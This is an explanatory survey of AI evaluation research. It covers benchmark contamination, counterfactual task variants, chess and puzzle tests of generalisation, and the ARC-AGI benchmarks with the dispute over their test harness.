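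Some newer models did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8k, by up to 8%. The Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy at nearly every size, but the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops (Spearman's r² = 0.36), which suggests that partial memorisation was one cause. A model with a clear drop could still solve new problems, as Phi-2 did when it lost 6% but got more than half of GSM1k right.

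An easier method is to compare a model's scores on questions published before its training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, with its scores on questions published afterwards. This can be done with existing questions if they are dated, such as problems from regular programming contests. But later questions may be harder, and new questions can closely resemble old ones. The stated cutoff also may not account for data that developers added in later stages of training.

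With either method, a small set of new questions gives an imprecise answer. Suppose a model gets 80% on 500 old questions and 70% on 100 new ones. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.049,$$

or about 5 points. The 10-point gap is therefore only about two standard errors, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 0 to 20 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 new questions. With 1,205 of them, as in GSM1k, the standard error would be 2.2 points. Anyone who tests twenty uncontaminated models should also expect about one gap this large, in one direction or the other, by luck.

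The calculation assumes that both sets are equally hard, which is often doubtful. *MMLU-CF* (2024), a version of MMLU rebuilt to avoid contamination, reports a score well below the 88.0% on the original. But it also selected questions by difficulty, so it's unclear how much of the drop comes from removing contamination.

A held-out test can also be too similar to public material. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, report an example from the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. A language model receives the grids as numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours in the testers' software. Yet Gemini 3 Deep Think's written reasoning matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as in ARC's colour code.

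This strongly suggests that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material, though it doesn't show that the model had stored the answers to the test puzzles. Chollet and colleagues think practice on public puzzles can raise scores on private ones if the two sets are similar enough. They believe such practice helped here, but can't say by how much or whether anyone intended it.

### SWE-bench Verified: faulty tests and leaked answers

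SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and then hidden tests check the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two defects in the benchmark, one that lowers scores and one that raises them.

Faulty tests lower scores. OpenAI audited 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a specific detail, such as a function name, that a correct repair doesn't need. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the problem description didn't mention. A model that solved every problem in the benchmark except those 82 would score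 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

Exposure to the problems during training is the defect that raises scores. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem over 15 turns to see what they could reproduce. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one problem from a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another fix word for word. Given only a problem's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the description and the fix. OpenAI published these as examples and did not report how many problems each model could reproduce.

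If a model can reproduce a repair on request, it was probably exposed to that repair, but this doesn't show that the exposure changed its score. The faulty tests provide better evidence of an effect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included a note that this parameter had perhaps appeared around version 4.1 of Django, the software it was repairing. Recall therefore gave it an advantage, although the source may have been Django's public release notes and not the benchmark. If all 31 solutions depended on such recall, they would account for 6.2 points of the score. The contribution of recall could be smaller if some solutions were lucky guesses, or larger if recall also helped on problems with sound tests.

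OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer and milder signs of exposure and did not produce a complete repair. But OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too. The research organisation Epoch AI also labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page about the benchmark.

### When does exposure make a score misleading?

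A model can have a test in its training data and still be able to answer the questions without recalling the answers. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found contamination of between 1% and 47% on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Contamination was associated with clearly higher accuracy on some benchmarks but made little difference on MMLU.

Zhang and colleagues considered two reasons why the leading models did so well on GSM1k. Their developers may have been better at removing copies of test problems from the training data, or the models may have been able to solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no sign of a drop, and it would be odd for Mistral to have cleaned the training data for that model alone.

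The best way to find out how much exposure to a test raises a model's score is to train two models that differ only in whether they saw the test. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues did this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026). They trained small models, of up to 344 million weights, with between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems, in the pretraining data. Up to 10 copies made little difference to accuracy, but at around 100 copies it jumped to its ceiling. When they reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to almost zero, so the high scores were pure recall. Further training on fresh text also weakened the effect. These models could solve hardly any of the problems without the copies, but a larger model might learn a method from them.

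Spiesberger and colleagues tried a more realistic amount of exposure, with three models of 7 to 9 billion weights. They split 250 questions from a reasoning test called MuSR into two halves and added four reworded copies of each question in one half to the fine-tuning data, which had 10,000 examples in total. On the other half, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained without any copies. (For Olmo 3, part of the difference came from the model without copies getting worse.) The models seem to have learned how to do that kind of question, since recall of particular answers can't explain this gain. A private set of similar questions would not have revealed the advantage.

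Spiesberger and colleagues call this "shallow generalization" if the gain doesn't extend to related tests. The evidence on whether it does is mixed. Olmo 3 did not improve on a related set of detective puzzles, but it was near chance on those from the start. In a separate experiment, training on reworded MBPP problems also raised its score on another programming test, HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so at least some of what it learned was useful elsewhere. The researchers recommend that developers report each benchmark score alongside a second test from the same field on which the model is already well above chance. If only the first score improves, the gain probably comes from practice for that particular test.

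## What happens when a familiar task is changed?

Researchers can also test whether a skill extends beyond one type of question by changing one usual assumption in a familiar task, for example by asking for arithmetic in base 9 instead of base 10. The changed task is called a counterfactual variant.

In base 9, 27 + 62 = 100. The right column is 7 + 2, which makes nine, so the result has a 0 there and 1 is carried. The next column is 2 + 6 + 1, which also makes nine and gives another 0 and another carried 1. A model that knows how carrying works only has to change the number at which it carries from ten to nine, but one that relies on stored sums, or on a procedure that only works in base 10, is likely to answer 89. That isn't a valid number in base 9, where the highest digit is 8.

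### Eleven tasks with one assumption changed

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) describe a task as a function $f_w(x)$, where *x* is the question and *w* is the background assumptions. An ordinary held-out test changes *x*, while a counterfactual variant changes *w* but can be solved by the same general method.

"Reasoning or Reciting?" tested language models on variants of 11 familiar tasks. Models had to add two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, follow programs in a made-up version of Python that counts list items from 1 instead of 0, and judge whether chess openings were legal when the knights and bishops had swapped places. Other variants involved retuned guitars, rotated drawings and logical arguments from false premises.

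A model could fail such a task by ignoring the changed assumption, so the researchers included an easy comprehension check with each variant. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one (30 follows 28, for example). GPT-4 usually passed these checks.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 all did substantially worse on the variants overall, whether or not the prompt told them to work step by step. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes dropped from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The models still beat chance on most variants. Giving GPT-4 worked examples of addition narrowed the gap with base 10, but the benefit was levelling off by 16 examples, and a substantial gap remained in bases 9, 11 and 16.

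In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple introduced GSM-Symbolic, a test that turns school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K set into templates and fills in new names and numbers. Models lost accuracy when only the numbers changed. Accuracy fell much further, by up to 65%, when a problem included a remark that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. A model can make this mistake without having memorised a particular problem. Nearly every number in a school exercise matters, and a model can learn that pattern from thousands of exercises and then apply it where it doesn't hold.

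### What a lower score can mean

Some variants may simply be harder than the original task. Wu and colleagues concede that base 11 needs an extra digit and that sums in base 9 are longer on average. Moving a melody to another key is also harder for anyone who first recalls it in the usual key and then shifts each note.

Difficulty doesn't explain the whole pattern. All four models added better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. If longer sums made base 9 harder than base 10, base 8 would be harder still, and if extra digits were the problem, base 16 would be much harder than base 11. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so these are probably more common in training text. Among the altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 did best on drop-D, which is popular with guitarists.

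Frequency in the training data therefore matters, perhaps because the model has stored more of the answers or perhaps because it has had more practice with the procedure. When the numbers grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases, which Wu and colleagues see as a sign of stored answers. But there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so practice with the procedure seems a better explanation for most of those sums.

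Models also scored above chance on the changed tasks. A model that could only recite could not get most base-9 sums right. Models that did better on the usual version of a task also generally did better on the variant. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) take a similar middle position in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*. They argue that a language model extrapolates from what it learned in training, and that the prompt determines which parts of that learning it uses. Given the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a model with no instruction training continues with 12. It has inferred from two examples that each answer is one too large, which is more than repeating training text. On this account, scores drop on counterfactual variants of a task because the training data contained less material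 relevant to them.

That fits the 2023 results well. But Bonial and colleagues go further, citing the same results as evidence that language models can't apply a known procedure in a new setting. The above-chance scores are evidence against such a strong conclusion even for the 2023 models, and GPT-4's failures don't show that its successors have the same limit. The claim also excludes agents and models with tools. This exception matters because software can do exact calculations that a model can't do alone.

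### The shuffled alphabet

People may also do worse when a familiar task changes. Wu and colleagues didn't test anyone, but they suspected that people would make more mistakes under time pressure and would recover if they had time to revise. Some results for people come from a dispute over analogies.

In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 and GPT-4 could solve many analogy problems as well as people. Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected that the training data might have included similar problems, and showed that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found similar results. For example, if a shuffled alphabet begins *x y l k w b f z t n j* and *x y l k* becomes *x y l w*, then *b f z t* should become *b f z n*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In a harder version,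 the last letter moves two places, giving *b f z j*.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that these problems also test counting, because the solver has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. Language models were known to be poor at this, so Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code. GPT-4 used the code to find the letters' positions without being told to, and then solved the problems about as well as people. Without code, it did clearly worse.

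About a hundred people attempted each version, and they too did worse when the letter moved two places instead of one, so a drop on the harder variant is not specific to language models. In Lewis and Mitchell's data, 46% of GPT-4's errors followed a valid but less abstract rule, compared with 39% of people's errors.

The reply has a weakness, however, because Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only its answer, while the version with code usually wrote out a long chain of reasoning. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from working step by step rather than from better counting. They also tested the version with code on only 120 problems, so they could easily have missed a gap of several percentage points between it and people. Even so, it is hard to see how recall could produce correct answers in a scrambled alphabet. Whether code or written reasoning made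 the difference, GPT-4 could handle an unfamiliar ordering better than the earlier low scores suggested.

### Do newer models still slip back to the usual case?

*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) tests whether models follow a database after someone has changed the facts in it. For example, if a table places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a question about the table should get an answer based on Rome. The test compares accuracy on the original and altered databases at three levels of difficulty. The results for GPT-5.4-Mini, one of the smaller recent models, were:

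| Type of question | Original database | Altered database | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read one cell | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 |
| Combine tables | 94.9% | 84.8% | 10.1 |
| Longer reasoning | 77.0% | 58.1% | 18.9 |

The model could evidently read an altered fact when that was all it had to do, but it became less reliable when it had to use altered facts over several steps. One possible explanation is that each step is another chance for the model to revert to the usual fact. Another is that a model can sometimes answer the original questions from general knowledge, without completing the reasoning, but cannot do so when the facts change.

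Researchers also use "counterfactual" for questions about what would have happened if something had been different. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked six leading models open-ended questions of this kind. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but all six were far from perfect. The rate of "premise drift", in which the answer strays from the supposed change, was 14.5% for GPT-5.5 and 35.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For GPT-5.5, gaps in the causal explanation were more common than premise drift, at 49.3%.

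*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) used computer programs to separate two skills: predicting what a program does after one input changes, and working backwards from an observed result to something hidden before predicting what a different input would have produced. Reasoning models such as o4-mini were nearly perfect at the forward prediction in code but answered fewer than half of the questions that also required working backwards correctly. The extra step makes the questions harder, so the gap is weak evidence about whether the models rely on recall.

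In these tests, recent models can follow an unusual assumption when a task takes few steps, but they become less reliable as the number of steps grows. None of the tests repeats the 11 tasks from 2023, so they don't show how much of the gap on those tasks remains.

### Chess positions that players never reach

In their chess study, Pleiss and colleagues kept the rules fixed and varied how familiar the positions were, with 500 each of common openings, positions after random moves and boards with scattered pieces. A chess engine, Stockfish, scored the models' moves in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. If $e_{\text{before}}$ is the engine's evaluation for the player before the move and $e_{\text{after}}$ is its evaluation afterwards, the loss is

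$$\ell = \min\bigl(\max(0,\ e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}}),\ 1000\bigr).$$

A loss below 10 means the move is about as good as the engine's choice, and a loss well above 100 is a blunder. An illegal move is scored as the full loss of 1,000, the same as being checkmated. Each cell below gives the share of moves that were legal, then the average loss. The figures come from a check in which the researchers read each move by its starting and finishing squares.

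| Model | Common openings | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37%, 648 | 18%, 893 | 4%, 989 |
| GPT-4o | 86%, 175 | 72%, 514 | 32%, 849 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 97%, 56 | 79%, 441 | 35%, 838 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 100%, 9 | 100%, 70 | 88%, 287 |

One of the study's two baselines is a program that picks a legal move at random. With little or no reasoning, the GPT models did worse than this program on every kind of position, except for GPT-5 in common openings. This was largely because illegal moves are penalised and the random program never makes one. But even when the researchers counted only legal moves, these models were no better than random on the scattered boards. The other baseline is Leela Chess Zero, a neural network that learned chess by playing against itself. With two seconds per position, it never made an illegal move and had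 an average loss of 25.

Pleiss and colleagues also define a generalisation gap as a ratio:

$$R_{\text{gen}} = \frac{\text{average loss on unfamiliar positions}}{\text{average loss on familiar positions}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means no gap. The ratio is misleading for weak players and, according to the paper, means nothing unless the model beats random play in familiar positions. The figures in the table give a ratio of 1.5 for GPT-3.5, which played terribly everywhere, 4.9 for GPT-4o, 15 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 31 for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. (In the main analysis, which reads the moves in standard chess notation, GPT-5's ratio rises from 16 to 25.) The ratio rose because GPT-5's loss in common openings became tiny, even though reasoning made it much better in all three classes and reduced the difference in average loss between scattered boards and common openings from 783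 centipawns to 278.

The paper concludes that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. Its evidence is that reasoning cut the loss by 77% in openings but only 65% on scattered boards, even though GPT-5 wrote about five times as much for the scattered ones. However, the largest relative improvement, 85%, came in the positions after random moves, and none of those positions appeared in the database of master games. Recall of whole positions therefore couldn't explain that improvement, though familiar structure may have helped.

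Leela's results are another reason for caution about move quality. Leela is far stronger than any of the language models, yet its average loss ranged from 4 in its best class to 54 in its worst, a ratio of about 14. A large ratio is therefore possible even in a player that has mastered the rules. These results don't separate the effect of difficulty from that of novelty, because Leela's training games presumably looked nothing like the scattered boards either.

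Illegal moves are better evidence than move quality. At the lowest reasoning settings, Gemini 3 Flash made illegal moves in 0.2% of common openings, 8.2% of positions after random moves and 51.6% of scattered boards. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. Claude often exceeded the answer length limit, but it still made illegal moves on 54.3% of the scattered boards where it stayed within the limit.

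Most of these failures on the scattered boards came from mishandling check, when a player's king is under attack. The player must deal with the attack at once, so most moves become illegal. The player was in check on 54% of scattered boards but only 0.4% of common openings. Depending on the model, 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on scattered boards were made in check. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9% of the scattered positions with check and about 0.9% of those without. The rules are the same in every class of position, but the scattered boards often require the rule about check, which rarely matters in common openings.

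Check explains only part of the increase in illegal moves. When the researchers left out positions where the king was in check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves still rose from 32.7% after random moves to 51.7% on scattered boards. People would probably follow the rules better. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment in which chess players had to recognise double checks on boards that showed letters instead of the usual symbols. The players were slower but made errors less than 1% of the time. However, that task is simpler than choosing a legal move on a scattered board, and nobody has yet tested people on these 1,500 positions.

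Claude and Gemini were tested at low reasoning settings, so their results cover only quick answers. The study also found that progress between GPT generations was slowing on unfamiliar boards, but that comparison used GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Raising GPT-5's reasoning to moderate reduced its losses on those boards far more than either change of generation had.

### Does written reasoning extend beyond its training?

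If reasoning helps so much, it matters whether the reasoning itself generalises. A model's written reasoning is also called its "chain of thought". In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch so that the researchers knew exactly what the training data contained.

The models applied two operations to strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem required two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string as well as the answer.

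The models got the whole chain right 100% of the time on combinations from training. Then the researchers trained on three of the four possible combinations and tested on the fourth, which moves the first letter to the end twice. APPLE should become PPLEA and then PLEAP. The models had practised both operations, but they got only 0.01% of these problems right. When a test included an operation that was missing from training, they got none right.

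In the test with the missing fourth combination, the models' reasoning was always correct but their answers were almost always wrong. In another test, models trained on the two different operations in one order were given the reverse order. Both orders produce the same final string, so the models got every answer right even though they got every intermediate step wrong. They were evidently repeating the order from training. A model can therefore reason correctly and still give a wrong answer, or give a correct answer without following the steps in the question.

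Zhao and colleagues also changed the length of the problems and the format of the questions, and they conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is fragile along all three dimensions. They support this with a theorem. If *B* is the largest possible error and Δ measures how far the test distribution differs from the training distribution, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap, then

$$\text{test error} \leq \text{training error} + 2B\Delta + \text{a sampling term}.$$

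This limits how large the test error can be, but it doesn't predict a large error. No error can exceed *B*, so the limit is uninformative once Δ reaches one half. If a model trained only on four-digit sums and took a test of five-digit sums, Δ would be 1 even if the model had learned addition perfectly. We therefore need experiments to show how well models handle changed tasks.

These experiments show convincingly that a model can learn to write fluent steps without learning a general way to combine them. It is less clear how far this applies to commercial models. Training on only three combinations of two operations gives a network little evidence that operations can be combined freely, whereas ordinary pretraining includes an immense variety of procedures. The models also learned quickly when the researchers added some of the missing material, equal to about 0.015% of the data. This suggests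 that much of what they had learned was reusable, although they couldn't make the first new combination without help.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A puzzle can also become harder without any change to its rules. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Thinking* with four puzzles, of which the Tower of Hanoi became the best known. It has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

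To move *n* disks, the player first moves the top *n* − 1 out of the way, then moves the largest, then puts the others back on top. If $M(n)$ is the number of moves, this gives

$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1.$$

Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on puzzles. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and then collapsed to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also started to write less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving skills.

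Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the researchers had confused reasoning with writing out long lists. Lawsen also objected, correctly, that the experiment had counted unsolvable puzzles as failures. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had meant the reply as a joke and that it was full of errors, but this objection still holds. Apple's revised paper leaves out the impossible cases.

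Lawsen's point about output limits explains less. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens (pieces of words). At about ten tokens per move, that is enough for a 12-disk solution, which needs roughly 41,000, but not for a 13-disk solution, which needs 82,000. The revised paper drops puzzles with more than 12 disks. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggested that models choose to abbreviate long answers, and quoted one model's output, which said it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. However, Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40, long before the end.

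Small errors could also add up. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete 31 moves without error in 73% of attempts, 255 moves in 8%, and 1,023 moves almost never. That would look like a sudden collapse even though the model's reliability on each move had stayed the same. A constant error rate doesn't fit all the results, though. It would put the first error at about the same move with ten disks as with twelve, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve.

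Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether AI systems fail at larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles only because the full answer is too long to write out. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and gave it the current position before each request. It still began to fail at around eight disks, so output limits can't fully explain the failures.

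Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, which takes 32,767 moves. They did very well, although he ran only a few trials. This shows that they had access to the general solution, but it is weak evidence that they worked it out, because the program is a standard textbook exercise. The failures to carry out a long solution are also weak evidence of recall, because a person who knew the method perfectly might lose track somewhere in 255 moves.

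River Crossing comes closer to testing how models handle an unfamiliar puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but it failed to get three pairs across the river, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of the larger crossings. A crossing also offers more choices at each step, whereas the standard Hanoi procedure dictates every move.

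When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable river-crossing puzzles, it reliably solved those with 100 pairs and a boat for four. With a boat that size, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, so the solution takes 197 moves but almost no search. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. Its difficulty therefore came more from finding a valid sequence of moves than from the length of the solution.

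## Can AI systems work out an unfamiliar task on the spot?

Most tests of changed tasks state the rules in the prompt. A harder kind leaves them out, so the system has to work out what the task is before it can do it. The best-known tests of this kind are the three versions of ARC-AGI. François Chollet published the first in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he co-founded, now runs the series and an annual competition.

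### Grid puzzles: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

A task in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and an output. For example, the inputs might contain green outlines of various shapes, and the outputs might be the same pictures with every enclosed area filled in yellow. The solver then gets a new input and has to produce the whole output grid. Each task has its own rule, so knowing one rule is little help with the next task.

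Chollet wanted the puzzles to depend as little as possible on schooling or culture. They assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people acquire in early childhood: objects hold together and move as wholes, some things act towards goals, small collections can be counted, and shapes can be symmetrical or sit inside one another. No puzzle requires language or facts about the world.

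ARC-AGI-2, which the Foundation released in March 2025, has the same format but combines several rules in one task. A puzzle might require recolouring each shape according to its number of holes, with a small key in the corner showing which colour goes with which number. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, people could often solve ARC-AGI-1 tasks almost instantly, while every ARC-AGI-2 task takes some deliberate thought.

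The Foundation says that people can solve all of ARC-AGI-2, but the average person scored 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. About nine or ten people tried each task, and the Foundation kept the task if at least two of them solved it within two attempts. An independent study found a similar gap on ARC-AGI-1. Its 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation tasks, but 99% of those tasks were solved by at least one of the ten workers who tried them.

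AI scores rose quickly on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. A preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, and the released o3 scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in April 2025. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Practice on similar public puzzles may account for part of this rise, since Gemini 3 Deep Think appears to have learned ARC's colour code.

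### Games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a board of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few buttons or click on the board. Nobody explains what the buttons do, which object the player controls or how to win. In the public game cd82, for example, one button rotates a bucket and another dips it in paint. The player has to work out that the small picture in the top left corner is a target, and that the bucket must face the right way before each dip.

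Each game has several levels, and later levels combine the game's rules in harder ways. *Schema* (2026), a paper about a system for playing these games, counts 25 public games with 183 levels in total. The Foundation uses another 55 "semi-private" games for tests it runs itself, and 55 private games for its competition.

According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation tested all 135 games on 458 people before the launch. It recruited them from the general public, without selecting for skill at puzzles. Each received $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, plus $5 for every game they completed. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation's technical report, says that humans can solve 100% of the games. As with the grid puzzles, this means that at least two people solved each one.

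### Why twice as many actions earns a quarter of the credit

A player who presses buttons at random will eventually finish some games, and this happened in a 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3. The Foundation therefore counts how many actions a system needs, as well as how many levels it completes. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) sets out the calculation. If $h_l$ is the human baseline for level *l* and $a_l$ is the number of actions the AI system took, its score for that level is

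$$S_l = \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2,$$

up to a cap. If the human baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 20, it scores 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. Only actions that affect the game count, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, so a system can think for as long as it likes between moves at no cost to its score.

At launch, the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. It is now the median among the players who completed each level. Suppose the second-best player took 10 actions and the median player took 16. A system that took 20 would score 25% under the old definition and 64% under the new one. The Foundation also raised the cap on each level's score from 1.0 to 1.15, so that a strong result on one level can make up for a slightly weak result on another.

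Later levels count for more in a game's overall score. Suppose a game has three levels with weights of 1, 2 and 3. A system matches the baseline on the first, takes twice as many actions on the second and fails the third. Its score is

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 0}{6} = 25\%,$$

although it completed two of the three levels.

The comparison at launch, 100% for people and under 1% for AI, is misleading because the first number means that somebody solved every game, while the second is an average of squared efficiencies. In *momom2's Shortform*, a forum commentary on the technical report, momom2 accused the Foundation of choosing its measures to guarantee high human scores and penalise anything below them. The accusation has some merit, since OpenAI later estimated from the Foundation's logs that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. But 48%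 is still far above the models' scores of under 1%, and their recorded games give little reason to think that a more lenient formula would have raised their scores much.

### How the models of early 2026 failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looked at 160 recorded games played by these two models. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private set, and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The researchers wrote a winning strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare it with the model's written reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

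Most often, a model worked out what a button did but not how to use it to complete the task. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth action that one button rotated the bucket, and by its sixth it had seen another button apply paint. It never combined the two actions to copy the target picture, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook new games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 took the game ls20, which is about combinations of keys, for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes it as writing, "The central object might be the ball." The model then wasted actions testing ideas from Breakout. This resembles answering 85 to the base-9 sum, where a familiar answer also displaced the right one. Comparing a new game with an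 old one is a sensible way to start, and people do it too, but the models kept acting on the comparison when the evidence didn't support it.

Models sometimes won a level with a wrong idea of how the game worked. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of the game ka59 in 37 actions on the false assumption that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, but the model kept clicking on the targets to fill them. It scored 2.04% on the game.

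The two models also differed in ways that their scores conceal. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory quickly and act on it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, often including the right one, but had trouble committing to any of them. In a game about mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect and then went on wondering about Frogger and the Tower of Hanoi. (GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the normal test, so this part of the analysis relies on extra games in a mode that prompted it to describe its thinking.)

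People can make up for such failures by giving the model a better harness, the software that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a test with Duke University in which Opus 4.6, using a handwritten harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's writers already knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. One game of each kind is too few to show how often this happens. But the 97.1% score shows that the model could read the board and send valid actions, so in the unfamiliar game it was missing a strategy, which people had supplied for the known one.

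### The harness dispute

The Foundation deliberately kept its own harness plain to exclude that sort of help. In July 2026, OpenAI argued that this plainness damaged the models' memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two faults.

First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol still had access to its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not to the plans or insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

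The harness also deleted the oldest messages whenever the conversation went over 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold only about 42 boards. Anything the model had seen fifty moves earlier was gone.

OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises older text when a conversation grows too long. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the result is hard to dismiss because the company compared the same model on the same games and uses both settings in its ordinary products.

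It also casts some doubt on the earlier analysis of failures. Winning a level without learning the game is roughly what one would expect from a player who can't remember their own reasoning, so part of GPT-5.5's apparent weakness may have come from the harness. Lost memory is a less convincing explanation for mistaking ls20 for Breakout, since a model can do that on the first screen.

Chollet largely accepted the criticism, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He still ruled out any harness that people had built for the benchmark or that contained knowledge of its format. He said general settings available to every customer were acceptable as long as testers reported them and the cost, even if using them made companies harder to compare.

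The Foundation now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes, so it measures whether the model can select useful information to keep without help. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use the memory features its developer designed for it, including preserved reasoning and compaction, so its results are closer to the performance customers can get.

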